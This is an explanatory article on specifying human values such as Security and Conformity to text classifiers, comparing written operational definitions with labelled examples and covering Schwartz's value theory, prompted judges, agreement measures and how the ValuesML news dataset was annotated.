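# Specifying a human value to a text classifier: written definitions and labelled examples

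## Values, definitions, examples and judges

A value classifier is a program that labels how a text relates to a human value, such as security, tradition or honesty. Researchers use these programs on news articles and social media posts, and developers of AI assistants use them on a model's answers to see which values the advice favours. People can specify the value with a written definition, which may be one line or many pages long, or with examples that people have already labelled, from which the program learns the pattern. Many systems use both methods.

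In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) use a sentence in which a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. The sentence comes from a collection of political news labelled by human annotators, who marked it as expressing Security. This label fits the value descriptions published with Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a research competition built on the same collection, because they include employment and the absence of recession in a society's security. Under a narrower definition that covered only safety in one's immediate environment, the sentence would not express Security.

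A classifier that Yeste and Rosso had trained on labelled sentences, without a definition, returned a different value, care for the people close to oneself. When they supplied the full article and two short notes on the security of society, the classifier returned Security. They added the article and the notes together, so the notes may not fully explain the change. A classifier whose examples of Security all described migration as a threat might have made a different error, since none of them would have linked immigration to stability.

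### Schwartz's values

Security is one of the values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz presented evidence from 20 countries that most groups understand a common set of values in roughly the same way. A value in this theory is a goal that guides a person's choices across situations. For example, someone who prizes security looks for it in both a job and a government. People differ in how much weight they give security relative to other goals.

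The 1992 version has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same range into nineteen narrower values and tested the division with questionnaire answers from 6,059 people in ten countries.

Both versions arrange the values in a circle, based on how well a person can act on two of them in the same decision. Defying an authority satisfies both self-direction and stimulation, so they are adjacent, but it conflicts with conformity, which is on the opposite side. In a later restatement for general readers, Schwartz (2022) gives power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as conflicts that people face nearly everywhere.

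Schwartz's circle of values is a continuum, like a colour wheel, and he conceded in 1992 that his theory divides it at arbitrary points. The theorist decides where one value ends and the next begins, and anyone who specifies one of those values to a classifier has to convey that decision.

The ten-value theory defines Security as the safety, harmony and stability of society, of relationships and of the self. The nineteen-value theory splits it into personal security, which is safety in one's immediate environment, and societal security, which is safety and stability in the wider society. The split matters particularly for migration. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, but concern for personal security did not.

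The older, ten-value theory defines Conformity as restraint from acts that would upset others or break social expectations. The newer version splits it into Conformity: rules (compliance with laws, rules and formal obligations) and Conformity: interpersonal (not upsetting or harming other people). Schwartz and colleagues deliberately left informal norms out of Conformity: rules, so a text praising an unwritten custom can express Conformity in the older version but not Conformity: rules in the newer one.

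The article with the minister's sentence also contains one in which a commissioner concedes that irregular arrivals must be handled better. The annotators labelled that sentence Conformity: rules, which is separated from Security: societal only by Tradition on the circle of nineteen values. The two remarks about migration, a few lines apart, therefore have different but closely related values. A classifier that had only learned to connect migration with Security would mislabel the commissioner's sentence.

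Schwartz wrote these definitions to describe people. Respondents to the questionnaire read a short portrait of somebody's wishes and say how similar that person is to them. A classifier has only a sentence, often about an event rather than anyone's wishes, so annotators usually work from longer definitions with added rules for what to count and what to leave out.

The method can also use values other than Schwartz's, such as honesty or a platform's ban on threats. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a set of about 266 values drawn from real conversations with AI assistants, each with a short definition that fits into the statement "The AI should prioritize ...". Conformity, with a capital, is the name of one of Schwartz's values, but a text "conforms" to any value that it satisfies. A blunt and truthful letter may therefore conform to honesty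 while violating Conformity.

### Presence and direction

A classifier that detects value presence, meaning any reference to a value, should return Security for a sentence reporting that police have defused a bomb and also for one reporting that the bomb went off. The two sentences differ in direction, because defusing the bomb serves Security and the explosion thwarts it.

Touché treats these as two separate tasks. For each sentence and each of the nineteen values, annotators record whether the sentence attains the value, constrains it or does not refer to it. If the value is present but its direction is unclear, they enter 0.5 in both columns. Yeste and Rosso merge the two columns because they ask only whether a value is present. Their classifiers would therefore correctly treat both bomb sentences alike.

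Direction has more than one meaning. In the Touché data it concerns what the sentence describes, so a sentence deploring the explosion counts as constraining Security, however much the journalist who wrote it cares about public safety. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) uses direction to mean the stance of a piece of advice. Its judge lists the values that play a part in the advice, then scores each one +1 if the recommendation favours acting on the value, −1 if it favours acting against it, and 0 if the value comes up without a commitment either way.

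*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a single scale from 1 to 6. Under its instructions, a value counts as reflected if the text supports it, and naming the value can never raise the score by itself. An answer that mentions security several times and then recommends a reckless investment should therefore score near the bottom, though a detector that only checks whether a value is present could well report Security. Before comparing two judges of Security, one has to check whether each measures the value's presence or the text's support for it.

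### Stating the rule or showing sorted texts

When examples carry the value, the judge is a function of the text alone:

f(text) → label

A developer gathers texts that people have marked as expressing the value or not, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match these labels as closely as possible, without having to supply a definition of a value such as Security. The trained classifiers in Yeste and Rosso's study are plain examples of this method. They are encoder classifiers, small language models (the smaller one has 184 million parameters) that give each of the nineteen values a probability between 0 and 1. A value counts as present if its probability passes a threshold, which Yeste and Rosso set at 0.18 after trying different thresholds on separate data. Once training ends, the classifier is fixed, so a user who wants a narrower notion of Security needs new labels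 and another round of training.

When a written definition carries the value, it becomes an input:

f(text, definition) → label

The usual form is a prompted judge, a large language model that receives instructions and returns a verdict without further training. Yeste and Rosso gave such models the names and one-line definitions of the nineteen values and asked them to list the values present in a sentence, or to answer NONE. Editing a definition can change the verdict on the same text.

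Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values*, built a task around that possibility. They write the judge as P(Y | V, C), the probability of a judgement Y given a stated value V and some content C. For example, if the content is a remark that assigns jobs by sex and V says that men and women are equally capable in any role, the right judgement is "sexist". If V says that biology suits each sex to certain roles, the right judgement is "not sexist", and if V concerns something unrelated, such as pay, it is "not applicable". Bang and colleagues point out that ordinary sexism classifiers also apply a definition, which they learn from the labels. That definition is the same for every user and is not written down anywhere. Bang and colleagues trained small models, so using a written definition does not require a large language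 model.

Content moderation has the same division. *SingGuard* (2026) contrasts classifiers that have a fixed list of harms with its own model, which must base each decision on the policy supplied with the text. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compare moderation based on written rules to civil law, and moderation based on earlier decisions to common law. They tested both approaches on posts from the social network Bluesky. Moderation policies can be much longer than definitions of values. Schwartz's definition of societal security has seven words, while Bluesky's moderation policy has about 3,000 and Meta's about 26,000.

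In the common-law half of that experiment, Majumdar and colleagues put earlier moderation decisions into the prompt next to the post being judged, without any training. Examples can therefore reach a judge through training or through the prompt. A prompt with no labelled examples is zero-shot, and a prompt with a few is few-shot. A system that receives both a written definition and labelled examples computes f(text, definition, examples).

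A written definition can be applied to new texts, provided the reader can tell what its words cover. A definition that mentions "stability", for example, may leave unclear whether living standards count. A labelled example settles this for one sentence about living standards, but the classifier has to compare that sentence with the other examples to work out which feature the label depends on.

### Scoring a judge against people

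To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that people gave to the same texts. Suppose people and a judge both read 100 sentences and decide whether Security is present in each one, and separately whether Conformity is present. The counts below are invented.

| | Security | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| People and judge both say yes | 15 | 1 |
| Only the judge says yes | 5 | 1 |
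| Only the people say yes | 5 | 3 |
| Both say no | 75 | 95 |
| Precision | 15/20 = 0.75 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Recall | 15/20 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 94.16% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Precision is the share of the judge's yes verdicts that people also labelled yes. Recall is the share of people's yes labels that the judge also marked yes. A judge can score well on one and badly on the other. Majumdar and colleagues found that Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on random posts, so everything it flagged was harmful, but it missed most of the harmful posts. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either is low. Bluesky's system had an F1 of 0.22.

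Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each value, which in the table is (0.75 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.54. Micro-F1 is computed after pooling all the verdicts, and it is 0.70 here because the more common value dominates. Yeste and Rosso prefer macro-F1 for data as imbalanced as theirs. Of their 14,569 test sentences, 1,151 carry Security: societal and 30 carry Humility, but each value counts for one nineteenth of macro-F1. Rakshit and colleagues average over the three stances +1, 0 and −1, so their macro-F1 is not comparable with one taken over nineteen values.

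Raw agreement misleads when a value is rare. The judge in the table agrees with people on 96% of sentences about Conformity, mainly because both nearly always say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept their own rate of yes and no but assigned the labels at random. For Conformity it is 0.04 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.9416, which brings kappa down to 0.32. Chance agreement is lower when there are more options. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), people chose one of ten Schwartz values for each text. Two people picked the same value 62.4% of the time, and kappa was only slightly lower, at 0.582. Kappa can also measure agreement between a person and a judge. It was 0.62 between Rakshit and colleagues' judge and the consensus of two annotators.

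When a judge returns ratings instead of yes or no, researchers often compare them with a reader's ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only their order. If a reader rates Security, Conformity, Tradition and Hedonism 6, 4, 2 and 0, and a judge rates them 3, 2, 1 and 0, the correlation is 1, the maximum. If the judge swaps its first two ratings, it drops to 0.8. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) chose this measure in *Whose Values?* partly because people use the same scale differently. Readers in the study often disagreed in their ratings of social media posts.

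Correlation can misrepresent agreement when most ratings are zero. If two people each see a faint trace of a different value among nineteen, their ratings are almost identical, but the correlation is about −0.05. If both see no value at all, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined, and Epstein and colleagues had to leave such cases out. They therefore use their correlations to rank methods and also report the average size of the error.

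## Writing a definition that a judge can apply

Schwartz defines Conformity in one line, as restraint from acts that would upset others or break social expectations. Many texts are hard to classify with this definition. For example, two careful readers could disagree about whether a procedural instruction such as "File the form by Friday" or a polite phrase such as "Thank you for your question" expresses Conformity.

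An operational definition settles such cases in advance. It gives the core meaning, a test for including a text, a list of near misses to leave out, a rule for telling the value from its closest competitor, and the exact question the judge must answer.

### From one line to a set of rules

Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short entries of this kind for the nineteen-value theory and later gave them to their classifiers as extra text. Nineteen entries define the values, 25 give guidance on applying them, and 14 explain how values differ or relate. The entries on Security: societal, together with the question that the classifiers answer, contain every part of an operational definition.

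| Part | Security: societal |
|---|---|
| Core meaning | The safety, stability and functioning of the wider society |
| Inclusion test | The sentence is about order or safety for a society, a country or a whole social group; the economy and national defence count |
| Exclusions | Care for vulnerable groups across borders (Universalism: concern); one person's experience of danger (Security: personal) |
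| Contrast with the nearest value | Keeping families, neighbourhoods or individuals safe suggests Security: personal; defending borders or maintaining law and order suggests Security: societal |
| Question | Is the value present in this sentence? |

The contrast rule is not always enough. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) includes a sentence about fake advertisements and websites that tempt consumers with discounts and holidays. The sentence's reference labels are Security: societal and Conformity: rules, but a classifier returned Security: personal. The error is understandable because fraud harms consumers individually and the sentence mentions neither borders nor public order. The inclusion test gives a clearer answer if consumers count as a whole social group.

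The researchers also tried adjusting the classifier's output to favour values that are close together on Schwartz's circle. This added both missing labels but kept the wrong one.

The errors that judges make are a good guide to which contrasts a definition needs. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, language models chose the main value in short Russian texts from the names of the ten values, without definitions. Across 20 models, they mistook Conformity for Security in 16.5% of cases, but Security for Conformity in only 1.9%. They also mistook Tradition for Conformity in 13.7% of cases, and Conformity for Tradition in 2.3%.

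The researchers then examined the texts that at least half of the models had misread in the same way. Eleven of these were Conformity texts that the models mistook for Security, usually because they substituted the safety a norm produces for the norm itself. A contrast rule for such texts belongs in both definitions, since each error removes a correct Conformity label and adds a wrong Security label. The study did not test whether definitions would prevent the error.

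### The ValueJudge definitions

Rakshit and colleagues call their judge of AI advice ValueJudge. They wrote an operational definition for each of the ten values. Three of these definitions are summarised here.

| Value | Core meaning | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Safety, stability, and protection from harm or disruption | Reducing risk, uncertainty or instability, even without explicit danger | (no exclusion) |
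| Conformity | Restraint of actions to meet social expectations or norms | Fitting expectations, staying appropriate or preserving social harmony, if this is part of the goal | General politeness or procedures alone |
| Self-Direction | Independent thought and action from one's own judgment or initiative | Advice that emphasises personal judgment, independence or defining one's own path | Just making a choice or considering options |

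The exclusions suit the kind of text that ValueJudge reads. Almost all advice ends with the user making a choice, so a judge without the last exclusion could apply the Self-Direction label to nearly all of it. Several other definitions have "do not label" clauses that require the judge to consider the purpose of the advice, not just what it mentions. Learning something new does not count as Stimulation unless excitement or challenge is itself the goal, and reducing stress does not count as Hedonism unless enjoyment is the main goal. General kindness does not count as Benevolence unless the well-being of a specific close person is a central reason for the advice.

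ValueJudge works in two steps, each with its own prompt. The first prompt instructs the judge to identify which values are present and gives one test for all ten. A value is present only if removing it would change the final recommendation. The judge should also omit a value unless it is at least 80% certain that the value is a main driver of the advice. Rakshit and colleagues say they prefer precision to recall here.

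One of the sample texts in the prompt is "Your parents expect this, and respecting those expectations matters here", which they label Conformity. The parents' expectations are the only reason it gives, so it passes the removal test easily. Other parts of the prompt are harder to reconcile:

- The definition of Conformity excludes mere procedures, but a tip further down tells the judge to look for advice about "following protocol". Advice to submit a complaint through the official channel fits the tip and may fail the definition.
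- The sample text "I wish I had more free time for fun" has the label Hedonism. It recommends nothing, so the removal test cannot apply to it.
- The second step has a score of 0 for values that the advice discusses without committing to them. Removing such a value would often leave the recommendation unchanged, in which case the first step should already have dropped it.

A judge that receives conflicting instructions has to follow one of them, and its designers may not know which. Writers should therefore check a definition against every example and tip in the same prompt before testing it on new texts.

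### Revising the wording until people and judge agree

Rakshit and colleagues reached their final definitions by comparing the judge's output with human annotations and correcting the wording to make the two more consistent, a process they call iterative calibration. They do not report how many rounds this took or what changed in each.

The final evaluation used a language model's responses to 50 requests for advice, divided into 160 pieces that included quick answers, more deliberate answers and single steps of reasoning. Two annotators agreed on joint labels for each piece, and the kappa of 0.62 mentioned earlier is based on these labels. (The paper's main text reports 240 examples for this result, but the appendix reports 160.) In a separate exercise, two people independently labelled 240 texts and reached a kappa of 0.81 on presence and stance together. The judge therefore appears to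 agree with people less than people agree with each other, although the two exercises used different texts.

A kappa of 0.62 shows that the judge can apply these definitions to AI advice roughly as these two annotators do. It is weaker evidence about new texts, because it is unclear from the paper whether the 160 pieces were also used to revise the definitions. If they were, some of the agreement may come from wording that happens to suit those pieces.

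Choosing the highest-scoring definition can inflate measured agreement, even when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team tries five wordings that all have a true kappa of 0.57, and each measurement varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 0.62 on average, and the team will mistake the difference for a real improvement. A team can avoid this error by revising the definition on one set of texts, fixing the wording, and then measuring agreement once on another set.

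The single figure also covers all ten values, so it could hide poor agreement on Conformity behind good agreement on Security.

Revising a definition can also change what the judge measures. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire, in which one of the four Conformity items describes a person who finds it important to be polite all the time and never to irritate others. ValueJudge, however, excludes general politeness from Conformity. It also counts preserving social harmony as Conformity, although Schwartz's definition of Security includes the harmony of society and relationships.

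Both changes may be sensible for AI advice, which is nearly always polite, but kappa cannot detect them if the annotators and the judge follow the same revised wording. A high Conformity score from ValueJudge doesn't mean quite the same as a high score on Schwartz's questionnaire.

Rakshit and colleagues gave up some consistency for a similar reason in another part of their study. They asked a language model how strongly each value should be encouraged when advising a user, and varied the prompt in several ways. Answers matched the most common answer 97.5% of the time when the prompts described values as behaviour, such as what the advice reflects, and 92.2% of the time with textbook definitions. They chose the textbook definitions because the behavioural ones referred to what to recommend to the user or encourage, which might have biased the answers.

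### Short definitions taken from a constitution

Some values come from documents much longer than Schwartz's definitions. An AI developer may publish a constitution, which describes how its model should behave. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* begins with 211 tenets, or separate statements of behaviour, that other researchers had extracted from the constitution of the AI company Anthropic. The authors reduced these to 66 named values in four steps:

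1. A language model checked whether each tenet described one coherent behaviour, whether a reader could recognise it in a single exchange, and whether a model could produce the opposite behaviour without refusing. Of the 211 tenets, 106 passed all three checks.
2. The researchers removed four tenets that were too specific to Anthropic or its models and three for which opposite examples were too hard to generate.
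3. They removed duplicates by hand, which left 66.
4. A language model condensed each remaining tenet into a phrase of 10 to 25 words and gave it a short name.

One result is "conventional compliance", defined as behaving in the conventional, expected way and following the established hierarchy of instructions, even under pressure to deviate for an apparent benefit. It resembles Conformity but concerns the AI's own conduct. The procedure also requires each behaviour to be one that an assistant could plausibly fail to show. This check is useful for any value definition, because a judge cannot measure opposition to a value if nobody can describe what opposing it would look like.

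The language model read the scenarios and evaluation criteria that came with each tenet but was instructed to leave them out of the definition. It was also told not to add balancing language, such as "while still being compassionate", unless the source required it. Each definition was meant to state what its own value favours, since other values in the set would cover the opposing considerations. The model could keep qualifiers that belonged to the tenet, such as "unless" and "even when".

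The scenarios would have helped a judge with borderline cases. For example, the value "no preachy tone" is defined as responding without unsolicited moralising or paternalistic judgments about the user's choices. Suppose a user asks for the quickest route home after several drinks, and the assistant gives the route but adds one sentence advising against driving. The short definition does not make clear whether that sentence is moralising, but a scenario about a brief safety warning might have.

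Leaving out balancing language also means that a judge scoring only "no preachy tone" does not consider competing values. Another value in the set favours declining to enable self-destructive behaviour, which would support the warning. Scoring all 66 values separately would not fully solve the problem, because the first step rejects tenets about weighing priorities against each other. The scores would show which values a response serves, but not whether the constitution favours the response overall.

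The filter also removes values about the most extreme risks, because models tended to refuse to write the opposite examples. These losses matter less for the study's purpose, which was to train models on one value at a time and see how their other values changed. Anyone using the definitions for judging would need to restore the exclusions and borderline cases.

### The question put to the judge

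A judge can reach different verdicts from the same definition, depending on the question asked. For Conformity, a reader might reasonably give the answers below about this invented piece of advice: "Follow the office dress code, because your colleagues expect it, although I think dress codes do more harm than good."

| Question | Plausible answer |
|---|---|
| Is the value present? | Yes |
| Does the recommendation favour acting on it? (−1, 0, +1) | +1 |
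| What is the writer's attitude to it? (−2 to +2) | −1 |
| How much does the writer resemble someone who lives by it? (1 to 6) | 3 |

For some purposes, it is enough to ask whether a value is present. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, use a language model to sort responses into those that express a value and those that do not, to compare a model's internal activity between the two groups. Sorting texts this way still requires a rule for those that argue against the value, because the labels "expressed" and "unexpressed" do not make clear where they belong.

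ValueJudge scores direction in its second step, which covers only the final recommendation. Its first prompt marks both Security and Self-Direction as present in the text "You should prioritize your safety, even if it means limiting your freedom". Under the scoring rules, Security would receive +1 and Self-Direction −1.

Zhang and colleagues separate compliance from endorsement. Their judge gives a similarity score from 1 to 6 for how much the writer resembles a person guided by the value, and a valence score from −2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong defence) for the writer's attitude to it. Each step of the valence scale has a description, such as +1 for a writer who supports the value but admits some risks and +2 for one who treats it as essential. A single score could mislead for the dress-code advice, because the adviser recommends compliance with a norm and criticises it in the same sentence.

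Zhang and colleagues checked the judge against three human annotators on 150 responses. The correlation between judge and annotators averaged 0.748 for similarity and 0.735 for valence, close to the 0.760 and 0.763 among the annotators. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A judge that always scored one point too high would still have a perfect correlation, so the result is better evidence for the judge's comparisons between responses than for its exact scores.

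Finer scales also give labellers more ways to disagree. In Rakshit and colleagues' prompt comparison, some versions offered five answers, from "strongly discourage" to "strongly encourage", and others offered three. Agreement across versions was 84.9% on the five-point scale and 92.3% after merging the answers into discourage, neutral and encourage. Some of that increase was inevitable, because merging answers can never lower this measure and the three-answer versions had no "strongly" option. Rakshit and colleagues adopted the three-point scale, which doesn't distinguish mild from strong support but is reasonable if a study needs only direction.

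The middle of a scale needs a definition too. ValueJudge distinguishes advice that never brings up Conformity from advice that discusses it without taking a side. But Rakshit and colleagues count both as 0 when they calculate how well advice matches a model's stated values.

A judge can also compare two texts. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* built its training data by asking a language model which of two responses better adhered to a value, with a third option for cases where the responses did not clearly differ or the value was irrelevant. This method suits training that needs a better and a worse response, but the better response may still violate the value, as when it insults the user once and the other response insults the user twice.

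### Repairing a definition of Conformity

Suppose a first draft reads: "Conformity means following the rules." Two invented sentences show its faults.

Under the draft definition, "Wear goggles in the lab, as the rules require, because the acid can blind you" counts as Conformity because it recommends following a rule. But the stated reason is protection from injury, which is Security.

The draft definition excludes "Don't mention the divorce at dinner, because your aunt would be mortified" from Conformity because there is no rule. But the sentence recommends restraint to avoid upsetting someone, which is central to Schwartz's definition of Conformity.

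Adding "and not upsetting other people" would correct the second verdict but not the first. The definition also has to direct the judge to the reason for following a rule:

- **Core meaning:** Restraining or adjusting one's behaviour to meet other people's expectations, obey a norm or avoid upsetting others.
- **Include** a text if it gives one of these aims as a reason for acting.
- **Exclude** the writer's own polite tone, and procedures that the text mentions without treating compliance as a reason.
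- **Contrast:** If a rule matters only because it prevents harm, choose Security. If a custom matters because earlier generations handed it down, choose Tradition. If the text gives more than one of these reasons, label each value. Do not supply a reason that the text leaves out.
- **Question:** Is Conformity present? If so, does the text favour acting on it (+1), favour acting against it (−1), or take no side (0)?

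The goggles sentence now counts only as Security, and the dinner sentence counts as Conformity with a score of +1. Advice to be polite to avoid offending someone also counts as Conformity, so this definition is closer to Schwartz's questionnaire than ValueJudge's is.

The repaired inclusion test wrongly excludes a third sentence: "Tell everyone about the divorce at dinner, even if your aunt is mortified." The aunt's feelings are relevant, but they are not a reason for the recommended action, so the judge would exclude the sentence instead of giving it −1. Changing the test to "gives or weighs one of these aims as a reason for or against acting" corrects this.

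"Cross only at the green light, because those are the rules" tests the distinction between Conformity and Security. It is Conformity under the repaired definition, because the only reason it gives is the rule. A judge might still label it Security because most readers know that the rule prevents accidents.

These four sentences shaped the definition's wording, so a judge that labels them correctly doesn't show that the definition works on other texts. It next needs to be tested on new texts and with readers who had no part in writing it.

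## Labelling texts as examples of a value

Researchers need labelled texts to train a classifier and to test a written definition on texts that did not shape its wording. Someone has to choose the texts, explain to the labellers what counts as an example of the value, and settle the cases where they disagree. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for the collection used in the Touché competition. The collection contains 2,648 texts and 74,231 sentences in nine languages. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the project from May 2023 to April 2024.

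### Choosing the texts

The collection has 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 political parties. For each of the seven EU languages, the team drew 32,500 random articles from a news monitoring service and kept those on topics such as immigration, health and defence. For each topic, it took 75 articles from mainstream outlets and ten from outlets that fact-checkers had linked to extreme views or misinformation. The leader of each language group then looked at excerpts from the roughly 600 articles left and chose up to 300 that seemed likely to express values.

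This last step saved expert time, since earlier research suggested that only about a third of texts contain identifiable values. It also made the collection unrepresentative of news in general, as Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge. About half of its sentences express a value, so a classifier trained on them may assign too many values to match reports and stock market news.

The collection also has little about private life, which affects its examples of a value. Of the sentences that Scharfbillig and colleagues print with the label "Conformity: interpersonal", one is about Ukraine and Britain signing a trade agreement, and another is about an American official urging Turkey to ease tensions. A classifier that learned the value from sentences about diplomacy could fail to recognise it in advice about not upsetting an aunt at dinner.

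### Guidelines and training

The team recruited 66 annotators to mark values in the texts and 21 curators to merge their labels. All had research experience with values. They first read the guidelines and practised on flashcards, each with a sentence and several candidate values. The English set had 238 cards in four levels of difficulty. The team revised or removed cards when it could not agree on an answer. Finally, everyone labelled the same speech by the President of the European Commission and discussed where their labels differed.

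*Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024) sets out the guidelines, which changed throughout the project. Annotators took difficult sentences to a meeting of their language group, whose leader took the unresolved ones to a weekly central meeting. The central team then added its decisions to the guidelines. This method fills gaps nobody foresaw, but labels from the first months may follow an older version of the guidelines. The guidelines include a consistency check in which curators sort all the marked passages alphabetically and look for near-identical ones with different labels.

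Several rules apply to every value:

- **Do not label single words.** A mention of a budget is not enough for Power: resources.
- **Label what the text expresses**, whatever the author or the annotator may value.
- **Ignore whether a claim is true.** The false statement that vitamin C prevents COVID infection expresses Security: personal.
- **Use the surrounding text only if the sentence is unclear without it.** A sentence predicting doom could express Security: societal, but in an article about chemicals that poison animals it expresses Universalism: nature.
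- **Look for the central message.** A report that someone referred Boris Johnson to the police over claims about hosting family and friends does not express Hedonism.

The guidelines do not always follow their own advice to stay close to the text. They label a sentence about an association that opposes abortion and promotes "the value of life" as Tradition, even when the sentence mentions no religion, because most societies associate that position with tradition. If the sentence instead says that the association makes abortions hard for women to get, the label changes to Universalism: concern. A classifier trained on such labels would partly learn how journalists describe a cause, along with an assumption about abortion that is not in the sentence.

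### Attained and constrained

After choosing a value, annotators mark it as attained, constrained or undecided. The team had considered having them mark whether the text presents the value positively or negatively, but attainment seemed more informative in pilot tests.

"Attained" also covers plans and demands. A call for a larger defence budget is labelled as attaining Security: societal even if nobody has raised the budget, and so is an appeal to protect women from poverty. A sentence about a woman who seldom feels safe at night is labelled as constraining Security: personal. A wish to have fun is labelled undecided if the text does not show whether the person will act on it, but constrained if a pandemic interfered.

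The guidelines favour "attained" in ambiguous cases, and annotators used it more often than "constrained" for every value except Security. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest that political news often invokes Security by describing threats to it. A classifier trained on these texts will therefore learn Security mostly from examples where it is endangered, and may be worse at recognising it in calm reports about stable institutions.

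These labels concern the event described, so "constrained" does not mean that the text itself violates the value. They are therefore unsuitable as examples of violations for a classifier that judges whether an AI assistant's advice respects Security.

### Agreement between annotators

Two experts labelled 82% of the texts. Only one expert labelled another 12%, because the project lacked the resources for more. Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

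alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, but it can handle any number of labellers and texts that some of them skipped.

| Language group | Annotators | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, nineteen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
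| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

Researchers often treat an agreement score of 0.667 as the minimum for reliable data. Only the Greek group reached it for the nineteen values, so even trained experts with detailed guidelines often chose different labels.

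Merging the nineteen values into ten raised overall agreement by only 0.06, so distinctions such as that between personal and societal Security seem to explain a small part of the disagreement. For a passage about hiring more qualified drivers to get children to school safely, one annotator chose Universalism: concern and the other chose Security: societal. The guidelines distinguish these values by motive (care for the vulnerable or preventing danger), but the passage fits both.

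The calculation compares only passages that two annotators both marked, with at least half of the words in common. It excludes cases where one annotator saw a value and the other saw none. Alpha therefore measures only agreement about which value a passage expresses.

### Merging the labels

If two annotators gave the same passage the same value and attainment mark, the system accepted the label automatically. INCEpTION, the team's annotation tool, used colours to show the curators where annotators had differed. The curators could pick one label, adjust the passage or delete the label, and they relied on the guidelines and earlier decisions.

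Scharfbillig and colleagues warn that this may favour the curators' own interpretations. The alpha figures describe the labels before merging, so they do not show how often a different curator would have produced the same final labels.

The project's two documents also describe the merging differently. Under the 2024 guidelines, curators should keep both values if both are justified, as in a sentence saying that the traditional way of making honey is better for the environment. According to the 2026 paper, the aim was to find one dominant value, and curators assigned several only if the distinction was unclear.

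According to the counts in *Beyond Independent Labels*, 48.7% of sentences in the finished collection have no value and about 6% have more than one. The second figure partly reflects the search for a dominant value, so a missing label is weak evidence that the value is absent. If the curator gave the passage about school drivers only the label Security: societal, a judge that also returned Universalism: concern would lose precision for an answer that one of the experts had given.

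Touché published the merged labels for each sentence, along with a machine translation of the whole collection into English. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, trained their classifiers on this translation. In their study of context, described earlier, they call the documents English, but the number of sentences matches the full nine-language collection. Only 10,305 of the 74,231 sentences were originally in English, so for about 86% of them, the classifier receives a translation of the sentence that was labelled.

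Scharfbillig and colleagues checked the data by comparing political parties. As expected, conservative manifestos scored highest on Tradition and ecological ones on Universalism: nature. These scores came from a classifier trained on the collection, and averages over many sentences can look right even if many individual labels are wrong.

### One written standard or personal views

Labellers can disagree because someone made a mistake or because they hold different views. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset builders should decide in advance which kind of disagreement to allow. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies the same written guidelines, whatever their own views, so a disagreement points to a labelling error or a gap in the guidelines. In descriptive labelling, people give their own views,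 and disagreement may be what the researcher wants to measure.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 people. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers:

- The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Kappa was 0.20.
- The prescriptive group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. Kappa was 0.78.
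- A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Kappa was 0.15.

With the short definition, people disagreed about as much as when they gave their personal views. One-line definitions of values may therefore do little to reduce disagreement, although the experiment covered only one task and a small set of posts.

Using one kind of dataset for the other purpose can make a judge's labels wrong. Suppose a forum bans threats and defines a threat as a stated intention to harm someone. A developer asks 20 people whether each post feels threatening, then trains a judge on the majority answers. If 12 of them find a vicious insult threatening, the judge learns to flag it, even though it states no intention to harm anyone and so isn't a threat under the forum's definition. Hiring more labellers would not fix this, because they would still be judging how the posts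 feel rather than whether they meet that definition.

The opposite mistake is to use labels made under the forum's definition to study how readers feel. The labellers' high agreement would look like public consensus, when they were all following the same instructions.

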